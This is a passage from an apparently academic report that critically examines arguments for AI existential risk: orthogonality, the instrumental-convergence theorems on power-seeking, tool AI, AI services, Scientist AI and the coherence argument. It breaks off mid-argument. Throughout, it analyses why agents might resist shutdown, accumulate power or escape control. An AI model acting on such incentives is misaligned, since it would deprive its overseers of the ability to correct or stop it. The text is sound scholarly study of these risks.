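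This is monster-adjustment. Häggström defends the claim that final goals are stable by redescribing the machine's goal, much as Rho defended Euler's formula by redescribing the urchin's stars as triangles. If we always allow this move, no change of mind could count against the claim, because each one would reveal a different goal that had been there all along. To his credit, Häggström concedes that his reply has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

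Defenders say something similar about people who reorient their lives. According to Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), they hold that such people never had a truly final goal, because evolution left humans with a muddle of competing drives. This version is better, since psychologists could in principle find out how muddled our drives are without first assuming that final goals never change.

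Totschnig himself thinks that what an agent wants depends on how it understands the world, in two ways. The first is that the agent's understanding determines what its goal means. For example, it is unclear whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip once a superintelligence has used up all the paper and all the people. A more technical definition only postpones the difficulty, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which the agent might come to reject. It would then be as puzzled by its goal as we would be by an instruction to maximise phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things released.

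The other is the goal's *validity*. Totschnig follows Kant in using "autonomy" to mean the ability to "give oneself the law". He argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal has force only if some higher value supports it, and would drop any goal without that support.

The point about meaning refutes the lemma that designers can specify a goal once and for all. It doesn't rule out strange goals, and makes it harder to know which one an AI will have. Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of controlling a superintelligence are unfounded. The argument supports only the conclusion about control, because an AI that might reinterpret its goal in any direction could still end up with a dangerous one.

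The point about validity is weaker. An agent that knew its goal had no deeper justification would be bothered by this only if it wanted its goals to be justified. Totschnig needs some reason to think that every general intelligence would want this, and Hume held that reason alone does not produce desires. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, also finds it hard to imagine something both superintelligent and so rigid, but is "not convinced that this failure of imagination is necessarily a non-existence argument".

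Dennis also argues against the defenders that an agent that would never choose an action it believed would change its goal might still choose one that did, because no agent can predict the world perfectly. And some agents would change their goals on purpose. Bostrom lists several reasons, such as convincing a trading partner that you will keep your word, or saving the resources needed to store part of a goal that will almost never matter. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and every paperclip in reach. The maximiser accepts because doing so will result in more paperclips.

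These cases refute the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal. Defenders now say that it won't do so unless the change serves the goal it already has. This is lemma-incorporation, because the original argument assumed that changing a goal makes it less likely to be achieved, and that assumption fails in these cases. The new condition also implies that we should expect goal changes in bargaining and under threat.

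Critics of the thesis also need a hidden lemma, that changes in an agent's goals lead towards benevolence. Armstrong asks why anyone who thinks goals will drift should expect them to converge on a few good ones instead of scattering. Häggström develops a suggestion of Armstrong's into a middle position, in which agents that reflect on their goals settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have to work out which starting points lead to a good goal.

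### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon don't offer a counterexample to the thesis. They object to combining it with another premise:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An AI with any level of intelligence could have any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", Müller and Cannon examine an argument with two premises: that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true if we interpret it charitably, but that "intelligence" then means different things. The first premise is about *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means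 to a given goal. On this reading, the argument is invalid because its key term changes meaning between the premises.

They try to repair the argument in two ways. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, since humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But if it could do that, it could presumably also ask whether winning matters.

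They illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. They say that believers in AI risk allow it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

Häggström draws the line elsewhere, replying that AlphaGo+++ can *consider* any thought that a human can but need not *accept* it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is false. His reply is easy to defend on that interpretation. If "negative utility" means suffering, the sentence may well be true, and he has to fall back on Hume's lemma again and say that the program would believe it and not care.

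He also argues that all intelligence is instrumental, because every kind of reasoning serves some goal. This would remove the ambiguity by merging the two concepts, but it wouldn't by itself settle the question about AlphaGo+++.

Müller and Cannon also discussed the paper online with readers, who raised several further points:

- One objected to the authors' remark that, on their interpretation, the thesis means an agent cannot even consider certain moral claims. The reader replied that agents can consider any claim without being moved by it. Bostrom's wording says nothing about what agents can consider, so here the authors are attacking a stronger claim than his.
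- Another offered a version of AIXI as a superintelligence whose goals never waver. The response, which the authors endorsed, was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. If that disqualifies it as a general intelligence, then general intelligence may not be what makes a system dangerous.
- A third asked why reflection should lead every agent in the same direction, since thoughtful people disagree about ethics.
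- Even if reflection always led to good goals in the end, somebody pointed out, the AI might not get round to it until long after it had killed everyone.

The authors acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another. They said they were testing the standard argument for existential risk, not trying to prove that there is no such risk.

Bales and colleagues add that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without first undergoing a moral transformation. They also suggest a way to avoid the word "intelligence". Gaining power, they say, depends on being highly capable at the relevant tasks, whether or not these abilities amount to general intelligence. The first premise then becomes a claim about systems that are good at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and military strategy, much like the systems Carlsmith describes.

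This is the best repair, a form of lemma-incorporation. Müller and Cannon exposed a hidden lemma, that the abilities a system needs to escape human control don't include a disposition to improve its goals. Defenders can now state this lemma and argue for it. So the paper refutes the argument as its proponents formulate it, but the argument needed a more precise premise and could keep its conclusion. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do "very significant damage".

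### Is the thesis true by definition?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. This definition can make the thesis look as empty as Alpha's "Perfect Definition". Armstrong expects some readers to find the thesis trivial.

The definition rules out the objection that a superb planner is unintelligent merely because it wants something silly. But it doesn't guarantee that a superb planner could exist for every goal. If we define a good driver as one who reliably gets where she wants to go, whether there could be a good driver who wants to go to the bottom of the sea still depends on facts about drivers and the sea.

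Similarly, the thesis could be false under the instrumental definition if no agent could acquire broad skill without also acquiring decent goals, as one reading of Railton suggests. It would be trivial only for an AI that consists of a planner and a separate slot for its goal, because, as Armstrong says, we could put a different goal in the slot. He points out that neural networks and humans don't work like that, which is why he needs his other arguments.

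Anyone who defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals can't also assume that an "intelligent" system has every ability we associate with clever people. They must show separately that this skill would be enough to escape human control. Armstrong thinks the thesis serves designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence is "not enough to guarantee positive goals". Only two of the counterexamples, the Tall Order and a strong form of Railton's entanglement, would undermine that warning, and no one has established either.

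## Instrumental convergence, its theorems and their conditions

Bostrom defended instrumental convergence in ordinary prose, as he did orthogonality, but other researchers have since proved mathematical versions of it. It is the closest parallel in AI to Euler's formula, because a loose claim became a set of theorems with stated conditions and critics then looked for counterexamples.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early formal version of the instrumental convergence thesis in 2016. As Tarsney describes their model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an agent distributes resources among separate regions of a world, with specific rules for how each region changes and how each round's allocation determines the resources available in the next. He objects that a result about such a specific environment gives only limited support to a claim about "a wide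 range of situations". Most later work builds on a more general theorem.

### The model

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, and a rule that gives the chance of moving from one state to another after each action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A *policy* specifies an action for each state, and an *optimal* policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 1, there is no discounting, and only the long-run average reward matters.

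Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents. They fix the environment and ask what the optimal policies have in common as the reward function varies, whereas researchers usually fix the reward function and look for the optimal policy.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In the model, a state's power is the average, over many reward functions, of the most reward an agent could collect from there:

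Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the best total reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E means the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

### A fork with three end states

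A simplified version of their example shows how the theorem works. An agent at a fork can go left to an end state, X, or right to a junction where it can choose between two other end states, Y and Z. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters. Suppose there is no discounting, and we draw the rewards for X, Y and Z independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1.

Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should go left if that state is X and right if it is Y or Z, so right is best with probability 2/3. Going right also gives the agent more power. At X, its reward averages 1/2, while at the junction it can choose the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With 99 end states on the right instead of two, going right would be best 99% of the time.

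If X stands for being switched off, and Y and Z for things the agent could do if it kept running, then most goals give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues make the same point with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing its scoring with arbitrary rewards. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one "game over" state forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

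### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of 2/3 depends on how we drew the rewards, but the theorem does not. For *any* reward function, it covers every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states. If the rewards for the three end states are 3, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements. X gets the 3 in two of them, so left is best in those two and right is best in the other four.

The proof pairs each arrangement in which left is strictly best with its own partner in which right is strictly best. Swapping the rewards of X and Y produces the partner, because it moves the highest reward to Y. So whatever the rewards are, at least as many arrangements strictly favour right as strictly favour left, which is what "most" means in the theorem. Here, right can be favoured in more arrangements than left because Z has no counterpart on the left.

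The claim that going right leads to more *power* also relies on counting arrangements. If we averaged over a single reward function that rewarded only X, X would have the most power of any state.

### The conditions

For the main theorem, which is about where agents end up in the long run, the conditions are:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows which state it is in.
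2. Reward depends only on the state.
3. The agent follows an optimal policy.
4. The agent doesn't discount, so it maximises its long-run average reward.
5. The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that by swapping pairs of states, you can turn every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger.
6. The outcomes in these two sets share no states with any other outcome that would be uniquely best for some reward function.

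A companion result drops the fourth condition and holds at every discount rate. But it requires a copy of the agent's entire possible futures, not only of where they end. It also requires that the agent can reach either region only through the choice in question. Turner and colleagues say these symmetries are hard to satisfy.

The fifth condition is the most important. Suppose that an agent that goes right can no longer choose freely between Y and Z, but must pick one of two gambles: a 60% chance of Y and a 40% chance of Z, or the reverse. Right still offers two options and left only one, but neither gamble is a copy of reaching X for certain. Now give two of the end states a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. Left is better in two of the three arrangements, where X has a reward of 1 and the best gamble is worth only 0.6. This invented case refutes both the claim that most reward functions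 favour having more options and the swapping step. It is therefore both a global and a local counterexample, like the picture frame, and the fifth condition excludes it because it lacks the copy that the swapping step needs.

The theorem is not true by definition, even though it defines power as the ability to get reward and finds that agents who want reward seek power. Turner and colleagues show this with another small environment, in which the optimal move is often not the one that leads to more power. With uniform random rewards, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with probability only 1/3. The theorem therefore needs its symmetry conditions to link optimal behaviour to power-seeking.

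### When one end state is favoured

Suppose the designers want an agent that accepts being switched off, and their training adds 0.5 to the reward for X while leaving everything else random. Right is then best with probability 5/24, or about 21%, instead of 67%. For a bonus of *b* between 0 and 1, the probability is 2/3 − *b* + *b*³/3, so a bonus of about 0.17 is enough to lower it to one half.

All six conditions still hold, and so does the theorem. It implies that if you move the bonus from one end state to another, right will be favoured in most of the resulting cases. If the bonus is on Y or Z, right is best with a probability of about 90%, but if it is on X, the probability is 21%. Right is therefore favoured in two of the three cases, but the designers have deliberately built the one with the bonus on X.

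A forecast requires our uncertainty about the rewards to stay the same when we rearrange the states, although the theorem doesn't. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, so for them "most arrangements" translates into a probability of at least one half. Rewards that systematically favour X don't meet it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. They also point out that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

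This is Garfinkel's objection about aeroplane windows in mathematical form. Counting the possible designs correctly doesn't tell you which one people will build.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define power relative to the best policy an agent knows. An agent with this kind of power may prefer a branch it understands to one with more options that it doesn't know how to reach.

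In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the results by replacing the assumption of optimality with a much weaker one, that the decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. He also shows that a larger proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the amount of power at stake increases. But Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that the result still describes tendencies across many possible objectives, not facts about any particular agent.

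Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to bring the theory closer to trained systems. By Clark's account, they consider only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This condition is a good one to add, because the goals that training could have produced are more relevant than all possible goals. But the argument assumes that the agent learns such a goal, and it is mathematical rather than an experiment on trained agents.

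### Does keeping options open mean staying alive?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we can predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if we know nothing about what she wants. A number represents how much she likes each "world", a description of how things turn out that is detailed enough to include her own choices. Gallow assumes that these numbers all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to exceed it by a given amount as to fall short by that amount, and that learning one number gives us no information about the others.

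It follows that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think her more likely than not to protect her own life, improve her mind or acquire resources. But he finds three weaker biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to choose acts that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, to preserve her desires.

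The bias towards preserving desires has the same structure as the fork. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds, while changing them gives her only one. If all three worlds' numbers come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. (This is a claim about what random desires tend to favour. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

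A bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans start with a round of roulette, so random desires will usually lead her to risk her life.

The roulette game is a counterexample to the step from "most goals favour keeping options open" to "most goals favour survival". In Pac-Man, staying alive leads to the larger set of outcomes, but in the roulette game the safe option leaves the agent with no further choices. The theorem is unaffected because it isn't about survival. Using it to predict that agents will resist shutdown requires the added condition that staying on leaves them with more options, which seems reasonable in most ordinary cases.

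The result about even odds compares only two complete plans at a time, so it doesn't rule out instrumental convergence. Suppose Sia has 100 possible plans, and 99 of them start with acquiring a tool. Even if she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, her favourite of all 100 will probably start with acquiring the tool. Gallow uses the same reasoning to explain why Sia tends to wait when waiting leaves more prizes to choose from. Whether an AI will tend to pursue survival and resources therefore depends largely on whether they open up more plans in the decisions it will face, and Gallow doesn't claim to know how to assign probabilities to those decisions.

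His third assumption is also questionable. An agent that wants paperclips will like nearly every world that is full of them, so we can infer a lot about its opinion of one such world from its opinion of another. In reply to critics of a draft, Gallow said that he had chosen the most natural way to spread probability over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. This challenge is fair, because anyone who says that "most" goals favour something needs a way of counting goals.

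Clark avoids the problem by not counting goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, switching the agent off too early makes success less likely, whatever proportion of goals are like this. This is Bostrom's original argument for survival with its lemma made explicit. Clark concedes that the argument establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, so it doesn't amount to a prediction.

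### Which kinds of power, and how strong a tendency?

Tarsney drops the assumption that reward depends on the current state. His agents face a finite series of choices and chance events, and may rank the final outcomes in any way. He assumes that we have no reason to expect them to favour one outcome over another, that we can't rule out any ranking, and that they aren't indifferent between all outcomes. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Given a choice between a more powerful and a less powerful position, a random agent might be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one (weak convergence), more likely to (strict), or certain to (absolute).

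Which of these holds depends on what "more powerful" means. Tarsney treats a position as a set of gambles over outcomes that the agent could bring about, and compares four definitions:

| The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every gamble the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every gamble the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
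| A copy of the other's gambles under some relabelling of the outcomes, and more | Weak |
| Such a copy, with room to improve on each gamble in every direction | Strict |

The second definition gives the most striking result, that every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would take at least a small risk to get that kind of power. But real choices seldom fit this definition, because choosing one thing normally means giving up another.

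Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one is certain to get what it wants in the first position and has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first and a 1/2 chance in the second. So neither position is simply more powerful, and to predict which one an agent will choose, we need to know how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

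The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find this attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or the cost of pursuing it was very high. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of such power. We may learn little from it about AI systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky.

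### How many states is being switched off?

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues uses a counterexample. He replaces the single "off" state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

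In the fork, this means replacing X with, say, 1,000 sheep-counting states. If all the rewards are independent and uniform, left is now best with probability 1,000/1,002, or about 99.8%.

If defenders accept this, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make AI safe. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The second reply is surely right, but it makes the number of options depend on which differences the agent cares about, and not only on how somebody drew the diagram. Rho and Gamma had a similar disagreement over whether the urchin's surface had 60 triangular faces or 12 star-shaped ones.

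So Dreamland exposes a hidden lemma, that the model counts two states as different only when the difference could matter to the agent. Defenders can state this lemma and argue that it holds for shutdown because an agent that keeps running can usually affect more of what it cares about. But they have to show this for the goals in question. An agent that cares only that its owner gets an honest answer to one question may not care about any of the extra states it could reach afterwards.

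Thorstad's second objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by counting the ways its values could be rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't have his actual values by chance. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime. This repeats the earlier point about a favoured end state, with upbringing in place of training. The objection is strong if developers can shape an AI's values about as reliably as a good upbringing shapes a person's, and weaker if, as Carlsmith says of current methods, they don't directly control which objectives a system learns.

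### From some power to power over everyone

The third objection is that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking over. The argument from power-seeking depends on what Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish this claim.

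In his view, a result about shutdown mainly helps to answer people who say we could simply turn off an AI that was trying to disempower us, and doesn't explain why the AI would try. That undersells the theorem a little, since it applies to most reward functions, not only those of agents that want to disempower us. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An agent could also seek "power" in their sense in order to be in the best possible position to save the whales. Tarsney adds that power needn't come at anyone's expense. For example, several friends ordering a pizza all have absolute power over the toppings if each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested.

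In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin attacks the step from some power to extreme power by asking what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely than some alternative would. Doing nothing won't always serve as that alternative, because it is sometimes the best way to get what you want, as when a job applicant will succeed only if he doesn't pester anyone. Sharadin concludes that we always have to name the alternative.

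For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none. This is worrying only if the agent has no other choice, and we could prevent that by guaranteeing it moderate resources. The claim that would imply danger is that extreme resources are better than *moderate* ones for almost any goal, and Sharadin thinks it is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar. A defender of the claim could answer that the million would help if the shop were shut. Perhaps it would, but the benefit is tiny and would justify drastic action only for an agent with almost no other concerns.

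The missing condition is therefore that the goal is open-ended enough that more resources keep helping to achieve it, and that nothing else the agent cares about outweighs that benefit. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible meets this condition, unlike buying gum. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that states seek power without obliterating every rival, perhaps because they place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

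### Is this lemma-incorporation?

Turner and colleagues replace three of the vague terms in Bostrom's thesis. An intelligent agent becomes an optimal policy, a wide range of goals becomes a count of arrangements, and power becomes average achievable reward. They state these definitions openly and warn that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. It would have been monster-barring to use the new definitions to dismiss counterexamples while claiming that the thesis had not changed.

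For their first theorem, they gave a new argument for a conclusion similar to Bostrom's, as Gergonne did for Euler's formula, and it came with its own conditions. This isn't quite lemma-incorporation either, because they didn't start from a counterexample and trace it to a faulty step in Bostrom's argument. The conditions pass the second test, since we can say exactly where the proof fails without the requirement of a copy.

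The later work is closer to Lakatos's method. Russian roulette shows that survival must leave the agent with more options, Dreamland shows that the options must differ in ways the agent cares about, and the stick of gum shows that the goal must be open-ended. Each case is a counterexample to an identifiable step in the argument, and each resulting condition helps identify which AI systems to worry about. Critics mostly present these cases as reasons to doubt the thesis; the suggestion that its defenders should adopt the conditions is this report's own.

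The surviving theorem is too weak to support some of the conclusions people have drawn from it. Turner wrote in his dissertation that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also put the chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within 50 years at about 70%, though he said he wouldn't give his full case for that figure there. A theorem about at least half of all arrangements can't support "very probably" without some reason to think that real goals resemble a random arrangement, and it doesn't cover taking over the world.

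The theorem refutes one common reassurance, that a machine would resist being switched off only if it had been given a human-like survival instinct. In the environments the theorem covers, most reward functions are enough to produce that resistance. The theorem also makes ignorance about an AI's goals less comforting. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But whether the chance is close to 50% depends on how often training produces agents that prefer X, and nobody can find that out by rearranging rewards.

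## Systems that do not pursue goals

The convergence theorems all assume an agent with a reward function or some ranking of outcomes. Several critics deny that a highly capable AI system needs either. The argument from power-seeking begins with the claim that people will build highly capable systems that pursue goals. If these critics are right, that claim needs more support than it usually gets.

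### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you can ignore it or change the settings. He thinks an artificial general intelligence could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent would begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given data D. The agent would then carry out that action, while the tool would explain it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

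Karnofsky says programmers can separate these two steps in most or all modern software, so they could leave out the instruction to act. The tool uses P to rank answers, but the program doesn't instruct it to make P large in the world, so he sees no reason to expect it to trick anyone. It can recommend collecting more data if that would help. He distinguishes this tool from an "oracle", a question-answering AI that earlier writers had usually imagined as an agent, either locked in a box or designed to want to be helpful.

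*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would list both, and the user would presumably reject the first. But this protects people only as far as they understand the plans. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, the user may be unable to check what else the sequence does.

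A tool AI might recommend seizing power. If you asked one how to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, its highest-scoring plan might be to take over every computer on Earth. So tool AI is a counterexample to the step from "power would help" to "the system will seek power", but not to the earlier claim that power is useful for most goals.

### AI services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a task. A translation system, for example, turns text in one language into text in another. To do this well it may need to know about history, sport and human motives, but its task is still finished once it has translated the text. Drexler thinks systems that prove theorems or design machines could be superintelligent and just as limited in what they do.

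Together, the services would have general intelligence in the sense that they could learn any task, although no single system could. If you needed something that no existing system could do, AI development services would build and train a new one. AI could also speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, because some services would improve the algorithms that others used.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If orthogonality holds, a superintelligent system could have translating a given sentence as its only goal. Acquiring resources or guarding against shutdown would waste effort, and developers who wanted an efficient translator would train that behaviour out.

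Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an agent, and that competition might produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He also accepts that a whole economy of AI services would tend towards most of the things on Bostrom's list, as companies acquired resources and developers protected and improved their systems. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", biologists' word for growth towards or away from something, such as a plant's towards light. He denies that they amount to a "will", since no agent has planned them.

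### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

The inference machine weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, then of two theories that fit equally well, one that is 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. The machine then averages the theories' predictions by weight instead of using only one theory. If two equally weighted theories give a 20% and a 0% chance that a new drug will kill the patient, it reports 10%, whereas a system that used only the second theory would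 report 0%.

Bengio and colleagues think an AI system needs three things to be an agent: intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, very little means to act, and no goal-directedness. They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier isn't goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it would be if its designers arbitrarily gave one category twice the weight of another.

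They admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next and having another program carry out each answer. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the risk of each question and answer, and withhold any answer that seems too dangerous.

### The coherence argument

One reason to doubt that such systems will stay as they are is the coherence argument, which Bales and colleagues trace to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It relies on the idea of *expected utility*. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent values it, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The argument is:

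1. Others can exploit an agent that doesn't act as though it were maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not be open to exploitation.
3. So they will act as though they were maximising expected utility, and will have goals in that sense.

The usual illustration of the first premise is a "money pump". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a set of preferences that would allow one. An agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Suppose it will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers, and will swap for nothing if it is indifferent. It starts with an apple, and a trader offers it these swaps:

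| Swap | Fee |
|---|---|
| Apple for pear | 1 cent |
| Pear for orange | 1 cent |
| Orange for banana | None |
| Banana for apple | 1 cent |

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. If it starts with $100 and never learns, the trader can do this 3,333 times and leave it with one cent. No utility function over fruit and money could produce these choices, because the apple would need a higher utility than itself.

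### Does everything maximise something?

Karnofsky remarks in passing that you could fit a utility function to Google Maps's actions, "as to any set of actions". The AI researcher Rohin Shah is well known for making this an objection to the coherence argument. For any system, you can write down the following function, where a history is a complete record of what happens, including everything the system does:

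U(history) = 1 if it is the history that the system actually produces, and 0 otherwise

Whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises some utility function. This is true of a translation program, a stone and a robot that conquers the world. Drexler points out that an agent also satisfies the standard conditions for rationality if it never does anything, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so can't contradict itself.

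If every behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, then "advanced AI systems will pursue goals" predicts nothing. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new system will resist being switched off. Learning that it maximises a utility function of the kind above should not change your estimate, because the system will have maximised one such function if it resists and a different one if it doesn't.

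This has the same fault as Alpha's Perfect Definition, because you have to watch what the system does before you can write down its utility function. A goal helps you predict a system's behaviour only if you can identify it from some of that behaviour and use it to work out the rest. You can do this with a chess program, because once you know that it plays to win, you can predict something about the moves it hasn't made yet.

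Defenders can give the claim content by limiting what the utility function may depend on. The fruit trader is irrational only if its utility depends solely on the fruit and the money. If its utility can depend on the whole history, the trader may enjoy swapping. People pay to ride a merry-go-round that returns them to where they started, and nobody thinks they are being exploited.

The coherence argument faces a dilemma. If utility can depend on anything, every system is already coherent and is under no pressure to change. If utility can depend only on things like fruit and money, an incoherent agent can lose out only if it has preferences about those things. A translation program with no money and no preferences about fruit, for example, cannot be money-pumped.

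The argument therefore has a hidden lemma, that the system already has preferences about outcomes and acts on them. Tool AI and Scientist AI are counterexamples to this lemma. If we add the lemma as a condition of the argument, it implies only that systems that already have some goals are under pressure to pursue them more consistently. Grace states this weaker version in her summary of the case for AI risk, before criticising it.

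### Avoiding exploitation without maximising

Another objection is that the mathematics doesn't support the first premise, even for agents with preferences. Bales and colleagues report that the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales both think the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility is less straightforward than simple versions of the argument assume. Thornley argues that the theorems don't establish what people cite them to show.

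The best-known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, implies that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, its choices will maximise the expected value of some utility function. The coherence argument also needs the claim that anyone can exploit an agent whose preferences violate those conditions, but the theorem does not address exploitation.

Cyclic preferences violate the conditions for having a utility function, and a trader can exploit an agent that has them. But another condition is that the agent can compare any two options, and an agent can violate that one without losing anything. For example, an AI system that chooses research projects might have no preference between a malaria project and a cancer project, and still have none if the malaria project comes with an extra $1,000, yet prefer the malaria project with the money to the same project without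 it. No utility function fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the malaria project would have the same utility with the money as without it.

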